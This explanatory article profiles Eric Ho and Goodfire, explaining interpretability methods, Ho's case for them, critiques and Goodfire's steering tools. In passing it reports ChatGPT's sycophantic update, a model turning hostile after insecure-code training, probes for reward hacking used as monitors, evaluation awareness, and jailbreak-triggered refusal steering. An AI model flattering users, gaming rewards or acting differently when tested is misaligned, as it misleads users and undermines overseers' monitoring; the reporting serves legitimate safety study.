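# Eric Ho and Goodfire: the case for interpretability as a business and a safety tool

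## Eric Ho, Goodfire and the basic ideas of interpretability

Eric Ho is the co-founder and chief executive of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, and sells tools for changing those workings. Ho's best-known claim is that nobody can make AI safe or reliable by judging only its outputs, and that researchers can understand its inner workings within a few years. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that pursues this understanding by examining a network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs.

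### From recruiting software to Goodfire

Ho came to interpretability from business rather than research. In 2015 he and Andrew Myers started RippleMatch in a Yale dorm room, according to UNLEASH's *Recruitment tech platform RippleMatch raises $23.5M* (2021). The company used AI to match students and recent graduates with jobs, and presented this as a replacement for job boards. Employers such as Amazon and eBay used RippleMatch.

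Ho was chief technology officer of RippleMatch, a title given by Work-Bench, a venture capital firm that invested in the company and later in Goodfire. Work-Bench's interview with Andrew Myers and From Day One's speaker profile of Myers both list Myers as chief executive. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, calls Ho the chief executive, apparently by mistake.

Dan Balsam was RippleMatch's founding engineer and later led its machine learning team. According to Contrary Research, he was the first to build AI into the company's products, and found it hard to engineer with a component whose inner workings nobody could see. He and Ho both left in 2023. Balsam took time off to catch up on AI research, then proposed a startup to Ho.

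In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, posted on 14 December 2023, Ho (2023) gave concern about catastrophic risk from AI as a reason for leaving RippleMatch. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed such risks. By then RippleMatch had raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers, so he was not leaving a failing company. Ho listed about a dozen businesses that might make AI safer and still turn a profit. One was interpretability software, though he warned that it was "quite early" for the research. He planned to start an organisation in the new year.

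Tom McGrath, the third founder, brought the scientific expertise. He had started the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next. He had written a document that closely matched what Ho and Balsam already believed, and the three founded Goodfire in June 2024. For months they worked from a windowless room at South Park Commons.

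Ho is Goodfire's chief executive, McGrath its chief scientist and Balsam its chief technology officer, the same roles that Deng (2024) reported in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Ho runs the company and makes its case in public. In mid-2025 Ho described hiring as a large part of the previous year's work. The hires included Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the field's founding papers at OpenAI, and Lee Sharkey, whose group had brought one of the field's main techniques to language models. They and their colleagues do the experiments. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for instance, has eighteen authors, including McGrath as one of three senior authors, but not Ho.

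This matters for reading what follows, because people often credit Ho with whatever Goodfire publishes. After the 2023 post, Ho's own main statements are these:

- In the funding announcement of 15 August 2024, Deng quotes Ho on the company's purpose, which is to make AI models "more interpretable and editable" and so safer.
- On 17 April 2025 Ho announced the company's second funding round in a post on Goodfire's blog.
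- Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which Ho wrote and the company published on 17 July 2025, is the fullest statement of why Ho thinks the problem is solvable. Ho thanks McGrath, Balsam and Myra Deng there for key insights, and another colleague for help with drafting.
- In July 2025 Ho gave a long interview to the podcast *Training Data*, which Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* transcribes. Asked when researchers would confidently understand a neural network, Ho answered 2028.
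- Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the funding announcement of 5 February 2026, carries no author's name but quotes Ho, who calls interpretability "the toolset for a new domain of science".

On that same February day, Goodfire published McGrath's *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*. It lays out what the company calls intentional design, a programme of using interpretability to choose what a model learns during training. Ho had used the phrase in the 2025 essay, but only sketched the idea briefly.

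### Neurons, activations, features and circuits

Engineers build a neural network by setting up a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure that changes them little by little until the outputs are good. They do not write the rules that the network follows. Anyone who has the finished model can read every weight, but the weights are not labeled. Elhage and colleagues compared working out what the weights do to recovering readable source code from a program's machine code (2021, quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026).

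The smallest part is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. If it receives 2 and 0, the total is 2 and so is the output. If it receives 2 and 1, the total is −1, so the output is 0.

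Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same geometry applies.

The field's central idea, the feature, builds on that geometry. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept the model uses, such as a dragon's wing or sarcasm. To measure how strongly the concept is present, a researcher takes the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A large positive result means the activation points a long way in that direction.

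Features combine into circuits. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Ho takes an example from work by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others at OpenAI, in which one feature detects car windows, another car bodies and another wheels, and together they feed a feature that detects cars. A circuit explains how the network reached a result, whereas a feature only shows that some concept is present. If that explanation is right, suppressing the wheel feature should weaken the car feature. The OpenAI group added a third idea, universality, which is that similar circuits develop in different networks. If so, what researchers learn from one model will apply at least partly to the next.

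### Superposition

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept. Researchers could then label the neurons and be done. Early work on Inception v1, an image-recognition model, turned up a neuron that responded to both cars and cats, and cases like it led to the hypothesis of superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. (Cammarata now reads that particular neuron as a detector for a V shape that cars and cats share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and the hypothesis itself is in dispute.)

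A small example shows how overlapping can work at all. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activation is a point on a plane, and the network needs to store three concepts. Only two directions on a plane can be perpendicular to each other. The network can instead space three arrows of length 1 evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.866)

c = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only concept a is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction gives 1 for a, −0.5 for b and −0.5 for c. ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, which correctly shows that a is present and b and c are absent. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts, but neither neuron has a clean meaning by itself. The first neuron, for example, goes up for a and down for both b and c.

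The scheme becomes less accurate when concepts occur together. If a and b are both present at strength 1, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.866), and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as if none were present. So superposition works well only when few concepts are active at a time. That is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with dragons, tax law or the Alps.

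Large networks have far more dimensions, so many directions can be nearly perpendicular, with dot products close to zero, and any two concepts interfere only slightly. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 0.01 in magnitude. In the interview, Ho describes the model as a kind of compression that has to squeeze much of the internet into comparatively few parameters.

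### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's concepts overlap, researchers must separate them to read them, without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few features. Ho credits Sharkey's group at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with first applying SAEs to language models, and Anthropic with making them popular.

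An SAE has two steps. Call the model's activation x. The first step, the encoder, turns x into a longer list f, with one entry for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the table of weights W_enc tests x for one feature, and the bias b_enc sets how strong the evidence must be before the feature counts as present. ReLU sets the rest to zero. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

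x' = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature, adds them all up, and adds a constant b_dec, which covers whatever the activations have in common. Training then adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, which keeps the SAE faithful to the model. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, so the SAE tends to use few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

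The penalty does more work than it seems to. In the example above, a, b and c add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) could come from a alone at strength 1, or just as exactly from a at strength 2 with b and c at strength 1 each. Reconstruction error cannot tell these apart, because it is zero for both. The penalty can: it is λ for the first account and 4λ for the second, and training favours the first. What the SAE contributes, in other words, is a bet that the simplest list of causes is the true one. (For the bet to work, engineers usually hold every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could halve all the strengths, double all the directions, and cut the penalty in half without finding anything.)

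The penalty also makes the SAE understate how strongly features are active. With λ at 0.2, the loss for the activation (1, 0) is lowest when the SAE reports a at 0.9 instead of 1, because the lower value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. One remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Contrary Research reports that Goodfire used a version of this, the BatchTopK SAE, on a genomics model and an image model. It yielded 10,240 features for the image model.

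A trained SAE produces a long list of unlabeled directions, or features. To label them, researchers collect inputs that strongly activate each feature and ask a language model what those inputs have in common, a method Cammarata helped pioneer at OpenAI. Ho expects the labels to improve as language models do. Goodfire has also trained SAEs on R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a model's size alone does not seem to prevent training SAEs on it.

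It is less certain that the features are the right ones. A low loss shows that the SAE can rebuild the activations from a short list of features, but several different lists may do that about equally well. Ho conceded to Sequoia that the concepts "aren't totally clean yet". The SAE is also a separate network that translates the original model's activations, so the model itself remains as tangled as before.

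### Probes

Researchers often want to check a model for one particular property, such as whether it is stating something false or cheating on its task. A probe is a small classifier that detects such a property from the model's activations. The simplest kind computes a score, w · x + b, from the activations x and flags the property when the score passes a threshold. To find w and b, the researcher collects activations from cases where the answer is known and fits the values that best separate yes from no. An SAE doesn't need these labelled cases, but its features may not include the property the researcher is looking for.

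Probes need little compute, since each reading is one dot product, and they can run while the model works. In September 2026 Goodfire reported probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend. The company proposes using them as real-time monitors.

A probe can still mislead, because it may pick up something that merely accompanied cheating in its training examples, such as a certain kind of task. It then fails when one occurs without the other. Superposition also causes errors. In the two-neuron example, a probe along a with a threshold of 0.75 always detects a when it appears alone but misses it whenever b is also present, because the reading falls to 0.5. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activation contains the information. To learn whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the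 output changes.

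## Ho's argument that neural networks can and must be understood

Ho made the full case for these tools in July 2025, in the essay for Goodfire and the interview with Sequoia Capital. His argument has five premises: external tests miss serious faults; researchers can observe everything inside a network and experiment on it; what they find there has order; the methods for finding that order improve as AI does; and time is short, because models are becoming more capable every year. The first and last premises concern why people need to understand networks, and the middle three concern whether they can. It helps to assess these questions separately, because the urgency of a need is not evidence that anyone can meet it.

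### What tests from outside miss

Ho's main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users wildly, urge them towards impulsive actions and reinforce their negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem from users after release. Ho thinks this happened because the company had little idea what it was changing inside the model.

Ho's own account complicates this, because OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off". Testing from outside did pick something up, but OpenAI had no way to trace the testers' unease to a cause. Ho thinks interpretability could make this possible through "model diffing", which means comparing a model's internals before and after an update, much as programmers compare two versions of a file.

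That is plausible, but it isn't what happened. Christopher Potts of Stanford University reviewed the same episode in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised together. By his account, people noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals played any part. Potts loves the field, but he had no success story in safety to point to, and he called this the hardest-hitting objection on his list.

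Ho's other example is an experiment in which Owain Evans's group trained a model further on only insecure computer code, and it began praising Hitler and talking about enslaving humanity. Ho argues that such training strengthens whatever circuits produce the bad code, and that those circuits may also drive quite different behaviour. Anyone who had tested only the model's programming would have missed the change, but Evans's group found it without looking inside the model, by reading what it wrote. So both examples show that outside tests can miss problems and explain little about them, which is a weaker claim than that such tests can't detect them.

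Much of Ho's argument in the interview rests on two comparisons. The first likens black-box evaluation to a clinical trial, which records how patients respond to a drug, and interpretability to working out what the drug does in the cell. The comparison is fair, but it supports less than Ho wants. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and regulators require trials even when the biochemistry looks good. Knowledge of the mechanism supplements the trial. Ho's most careful version of the claim is close to this. He says that looking inside a network gives extra evidence, which it would be wasteful to ignore.

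Ho made the second comparison, to the steam engine, after Roelof Botha, one of the Sequoia interviewers, objected that people had often made medicines and engines work without understanding them. Ho said that builders made boilers bigger and raised the pressure, which went reasonably well except that engines sometimes blew up, and that thermodynamics later made engines safer and better. He conceded that the engine had started the Industrial Revolution by then. (Ho puts its invention in the early 17th century, but Thomas Newcomen's engine dates from 1712.) Because the engine changed the world long before the theory existed, the example shows that understanding helps eventually but gives little support to the claim that people *must* understand AI first.

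Ho's claim that neural networks must be understood holds only if AI failures would be much worse than burst boilers and we won't have a century to learn from them. He believes both, since he expects AI to take over critical jobs such as running the power grid and expects progress to be fast. The "must" therefore depends on the fifth premise, which the steam engine example doesn't support.

### Full access and orderly structure

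The second premise is the easiest to accept. A neuroscientist may work for years to get a usable signal from one brain cell, while someone studying a neural network can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as the budget allows. Potts similarly answers people who think the project is hopeless by arguing that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding.

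However, only those who hold a model's weights have this access. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on laboratories' models with unpublished designs. Access was also never the main obstacle to understanding. Someone with a complete book in an unknown script can see every mark on the page, but can decipher it only if the marks follow rules that a person can learn.

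So Ho's third premise is that networks contain orderly structure. His neatest example is addition. Other researchers found that language models, without being programmed to, place numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them by rotation. A simplified version is a dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. Adding 7 and 5 means turning the dial from 0 by 252 degrees and then by 180. The total is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, so the dial stops at 2, the last digit of 12.

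Goodfire's own main example is Evo 2, a model built by the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. It reads a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical letters of DNA, and predicts the next one. Ho calls it "narrowly superhuman", and the hope is that it has picked up biology that people don't know yet. The work went in three steps:

1. Goodfire trained SAEs on Evo 2's activations to extract a list of features.
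2. It compared these features with stretches of DNA that biologists had already annotated, such as the genes for transfer RNA (a molecule that cells use in building proteins) and the places where coding sequences start. Some features matched.
3. That left the features with no match. As Ho told Sequoia, these might stand for unknown biology, or they might only be steps in the model's own computation.

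Goodfire also found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations. Ho takes this as a sign that models may learn the natural categories of their subject.

Ho doesn't say how many features matched an annotation or how accurately the activations place a species. He also reports no unmatched feature that a laboratory later confirmed as new biology, and in the interview he describes such discoveries as a hope. The matches still have some value as evidence, because the annotations come from outside the model and can show that a researcher has misread a feature, which is rarely possible with a feature for sarcasm.

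The tree of life is harder to assess because biologists build it largely by comparing DNA, so any program that groups similar sequences will recover some of it. A useful test would measure how much better Evo 2's activations recover the tree than a simple count of short DNA strings does. Similarly, SAEs can extract tidy-looking features even from a network with random weights, since some of the order is already in the data. To find out how much the model has learned, researchers need to run the same tools on an untrained copy.

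### Using AI to interpret AI, and the 2028 prediction

Botha asked Ho whether the work was Sisyphean, given that models keep getting bigger and more complicated. Ho replied with his fourth premise, that a larger model mostly means training a larger SAE, and that the language models that label the SAE's features keep getting better. In the essay Ho adds that Goodfire already uses AI agents for its research, and that the field's potential is largely untested because, he guesses, fewer than 150 people in the world work on it full time.

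This is a good argument about labour, but it does not settle whether the SAE has found the right features, since a better labeller can write a fluent description of a direction that the model never uses. It also assumes that the AI doing the labelling is trustworthy, which is awkward if the purpose is to catch untrustworthy AI.

The fifth premise comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. In an essay on the urgency of interpretability, Amodei hoped that the field could succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". Ho agrees that interpretability is in a race with the growing power of models, and in February 2026 he put it more strongly. "I think what we're doing right now is quite reckless," he told Bloomberg in an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI*. He asked how anyone could rely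 on something they don't understand. Ho's company sells ways to understand models, so he has an obvious interest in saying this, particularly in the week of a funding round. But he gave worry about catastrophic risk as a reason for changing careers in 2023, before Goodfire existed.

At the end of the Sequoia interview, in a round of quick predictions, Sonya Huang asked Ho whether people would ever confidently understand a neural network, and when. "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out," Ho said, and he told the interviewers to hold him to it.

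That will be difficult, because he didn't say what would count. The closest he came to a criterion was earlier in the conversation, when he said that researchers can measure what percentage of a network they explain by reconstructing it, and then work to raise that percentage. But a perfect reconstruction could still consist of features that nobody understands. Ho also said that success might not look like a list of features and circuits, and might need a new idea of what a model's basic units are. The essay from the same month is much more guarded. It describes the timeline as uncertain and success as "not guaranteed", and acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained. The essay is probably the better guide to what he believes.

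### DeepMind and Anthropic turn to practical problems

Two of the strongest interpretability teams have since moved away from the goal that Ho set for 2028. The first was Google DeepMind's, which McGrath founded and Neel Nanda now leads. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. They would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. They also recommended "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and inventing something new only when those fail.

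SAEs had done badly by this standard. Earlier in 2025 the team reported that ordinary probes beat SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complicated methods. Introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, Wiblin said that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead" and that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

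This bears on the fourth premise. SAEs do scale, in that people can train them on very large models, but DeepMind's team found that scaling them had not made them the best tool for jobs people wanted done.

*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a response to the DeepMind post, reasonably replies that this standard favours whatever beats a simple baseline today, and so crowds out work aimed at understanding, even if that work would have proved useful later. Potts's answer to sceptics also helps Ho. He lists cases where interpretability has improved models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for tracing what an image classifier responds to, and it helped them build one that beat the best of its day. He also answers the claim that scale always beats human insight, pointing out that studying how models track word order led to designs that scale better. But these are examples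 of useful partial understanding, which DeepMind's team would happily accept, and they don't make a complete account any more likely.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

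These reasons support Ho's first premise better than either of his own examples does. Anthropic and others worry that black-box methods will get worse as models improve, because more of the reasoning happens internally instead of in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to look inside its models to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems, where it matters what the model was "thinking". It now runs interpretability-based monitors in production, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Potts's complaint from 2025 that safety had no success story is therefore partly out of date. The need Ho described has grown, and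 the teams best placed to meet it are using partial tools and no longer make plans that depend on a full explanation.

### Goodfire changes its mind about superposition

Goodfire, by contrast, has become more optimistic, but for different reasons. In the 2025 interview, Ho listed "understanding and mostly resolving superposition" among the field's key achievements. Botha asked whether the success of SAEs meant that superposition wasn't real. Ho answered that it was real, and that a second model could unscramble the neurons.

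Fifteen months later a Goodfire researcher argued that most of those neurons had never been scrambled. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the field misread its main evidence for superposition, including a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found themselves in 2019. In that circuit, an image model seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. (The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, drew the interest of OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.)

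The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the last layer of the original network, almost no neuron was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they lack capacity, because the small versions should then have done so the most.

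The evidence is less direct for language models. A neuron in these models can go strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. His estimates depend heavily on what counts as one job, and he admits that the percentages change with the threshold. One of his examples is a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". He sees this as a branch putting out smaller branches, but a sceptic could see three things that nobody would have grouped together in advance.

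The follow-up study is more exact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The team asked three things:

- *How many neurons matter at once?* They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at each step. The model's loss, its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.
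- *How many jobs does a neuron have?* They traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had one job, or one that far outweighed the rest, though the team says that some really are mixed.
- *Can a short description predict the neuron?* AI agents wrote the descriptions. From these, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. The team also switched neurons off and put in values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair.

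The third test matters most, because a wrong description would fail it. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, since random text is an easy comparison. A vague label like "American places" would score well even for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. The 73% is a stricter result, though it covers only strong activations.

Independent work partly supports this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model helps with both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

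Others were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure and Cammarata's 90% do not really conflict, because a person can know what nearly every part of a model responds to without knowing how the parts together produce a given result. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

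The most concrete criticism also concerns combinations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted the neurons each must keep per token. Larger models must keep more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
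| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, which still leaves 286,000 neurons to explain for a single token. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure left out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the study reported. testingthewaters argues that a description is useful when it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The tests should therefore include gibberish, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and patterns that it meets for the first time in the prompt, which are also the cases that matter most for safety.

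If the neuron results hold up, they help Ho's second and third premises most. Full access is much more useful when the parts researchers can see are meaningful, and the structure would belong to the network itself rather than to a second model's translation of it. The fourth premise would gain a little, since agents could write descriptions without anyone training an SAE first, but the growing neuron counts weigh against it. The results would undermine Ho's 2025 account of the field's progress, because the problem he thought SAEs had mostly resolved would mostly not have existed, though he did say in the same interview that understanding might require a new idea of a model's basic units.

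Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, takes a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects no single method to win, and wants one tool for the residual stream, another for the attention layers that move information between words, and direct study of the neurons, which he already considers fairly tractable.

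## Editing models and using their internals in training

Ho promises that interpretability will help people shape models as well as understand them. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he looks forward to opening up a network so that people can "intentionally design it rather than just kind of grow it from data". Goodfire began more modestly, with tools for editing a trained model while it runs. In 2026 it also began publishing work on controlling what a model learns during training.

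### Ember and the Llama releases

Goodfire's first public tool, released in September 2024, was a chat window for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with an SAE attached at layer 19. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how an edit works. The SAE splits the activation into features and a remainder that the features don't capture. The user turns one feature up or down, the decoder rebuilds the activation, and the software adds the remainder back unchanged before the model continues. This keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the output.

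Some features gave reliable control, while others that looked similar did almost nothing. Goodfire guessed that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an edit at layer 19 would reach only part of them. Editing one feature was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often required editing several, perhaps because SAEs tend to learn near-duplicates of the same feature.

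Ember followed in December 2024 and gave programmers the same controls through an API, an interface that other software can call, for Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B. A developer could type a short description of the behaviour they wanted, and a function called Auto Steer would choose which features to adjust and by how much. Developers could also make an edit conditional. In Goodfire's example, the program turned up the model's refusal feature when it detected the pattern of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. Goodfire tested this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak dataset, and reported that the model became drastically more resistant without losing speed or performance.

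Developers could also use feature readings to classify text. A decision tree using three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", judged the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since always guessing the most common label may also do well. All of these demonstrations came from the vendor itself.

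Goodfire later released the SAEs themselves for anyone to download. Goodfire reports that the 8B SAE reads layer 19 and represents a token with about 91 active features, while the 70B SAE reads layer 50 and uses about 121. For safety, the company removed about 30% of the features from the 8B SAE and 3.5% from the 70B one, according to McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Those shares include dead features, which never fire, so they overstate how much was harmful. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which came from the real chat logs in the training data. Safety researchers could ask for the full set.

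Paint with Ember, from 2025, applied the idea to images. A user painted a concept onto a canvas, and an image model drew it there. Anyone could see whether the concept appeared in the right place, but a demonstration like this doesn't measure what else the edit changed.

Goodfire deprecated the SAE demo and its API in February 2026. That same month it described a "model design environment" that it was using with customers, and it now sells a platform called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico as a workspace where an AI agent plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. People can still experiment with Llama on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, which supports the 70B SAE.

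### Why edits have side effects

A small example shows how an edit can spread. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and a developer wants more of a feature whose direction is (0.6, 0.8). Steering at strength 3 adds three times that direction:

(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The feature's reading, which is the dot product of its direction with the activation, rises from 2 to 5 as intended. But the reading of a second feature, along (1, 0), also rises, from 2 to 3.8. This unwanted rise of 1.8 equals the strength of the edit (3) times the dot product of the two directions (0.6). An edit therefore leaves another feature's reading unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular.

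The developer could push along (0, 1) instead. Adding 3.75 in that direction gives (2, 4.75), which takes the first feature to 5 and leaves the second at 2. But a third feature along (0, 1) then rises from 1 to 4.75, compared with 3.4 under the original edit. With two numbers to adjust, the developer can set at most two readings independently, and under superposition a model has more features than dimensions. This helps explain why Ho acknowledged in 2025 that making precise edits without side effects was still an unsolved problem.

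Goodfire had already seen such damage in a real model. McGrath and colleagues, including Ho, asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At strength 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6 the facts were mostly right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, and some measurements were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but Claude still gave the answer a high score because it was grading only coherence and pirate style. The team doesn't know how steering damages the recall of facts, so overlapping directions are only one possible explanation. A developer who checks only for the wanted behaviour won't notice this kind of damage.

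Balsam now favours a different explanation. In a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that the old demo had a "sweet spot" between too little steering, which did nothing, and too much, which made the model produce gibberish. He attributes this to pushing activations in straight lines when many concepts lie on curves. For instance, models represent the days of the week around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, not close to any day. Steering along the curve works better, and Goodfire has used it to control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein, which it had struggled to do before.

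Some edits seem to correct a model without side effects. Language models tend to say yes when asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because their friends have had eight. Balsam says a colleague traced this to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks, and that turning it up corrected the answer without other effects. He gives no test results for the absence of other effects, which is harder to show than the corrected answer.

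For many purposes, a developer can more easily tell the model what to do. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model fixate on the monument, found that even improved SAE steering worked less well than a direct instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's. Combining several features didn't make the control more robust either. The results for SAE steering were worse in an earlier benchmark, AxBench, where prompting came first, fine-tuning (further training on examples) came second, and steering was not competitive.

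Unlike instructions, steering edits the model's activations, so in principle a user can't talk the model out of it. That makes the jailbreak defence the most promising of Ember's uses, though it still depends on recognising the attack.

Balsam himself calls steering "cheating". It proves that researchers have found a mechanism that matters, but it leaves the fault in the model. He would like training to set the neuron correctly from the start.

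### Choosing what a model learns

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check: engineers choose the data, train the model, test it, and adjust the data if they dislike the result. With intentional design, he wants engineers to see what a model would learn from each example, and to choose what it learns, before the weights change. In his example, training on many basic maths texts written in the voice of a pirate makes a model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. At present, engineers can't keep one effect without the other.

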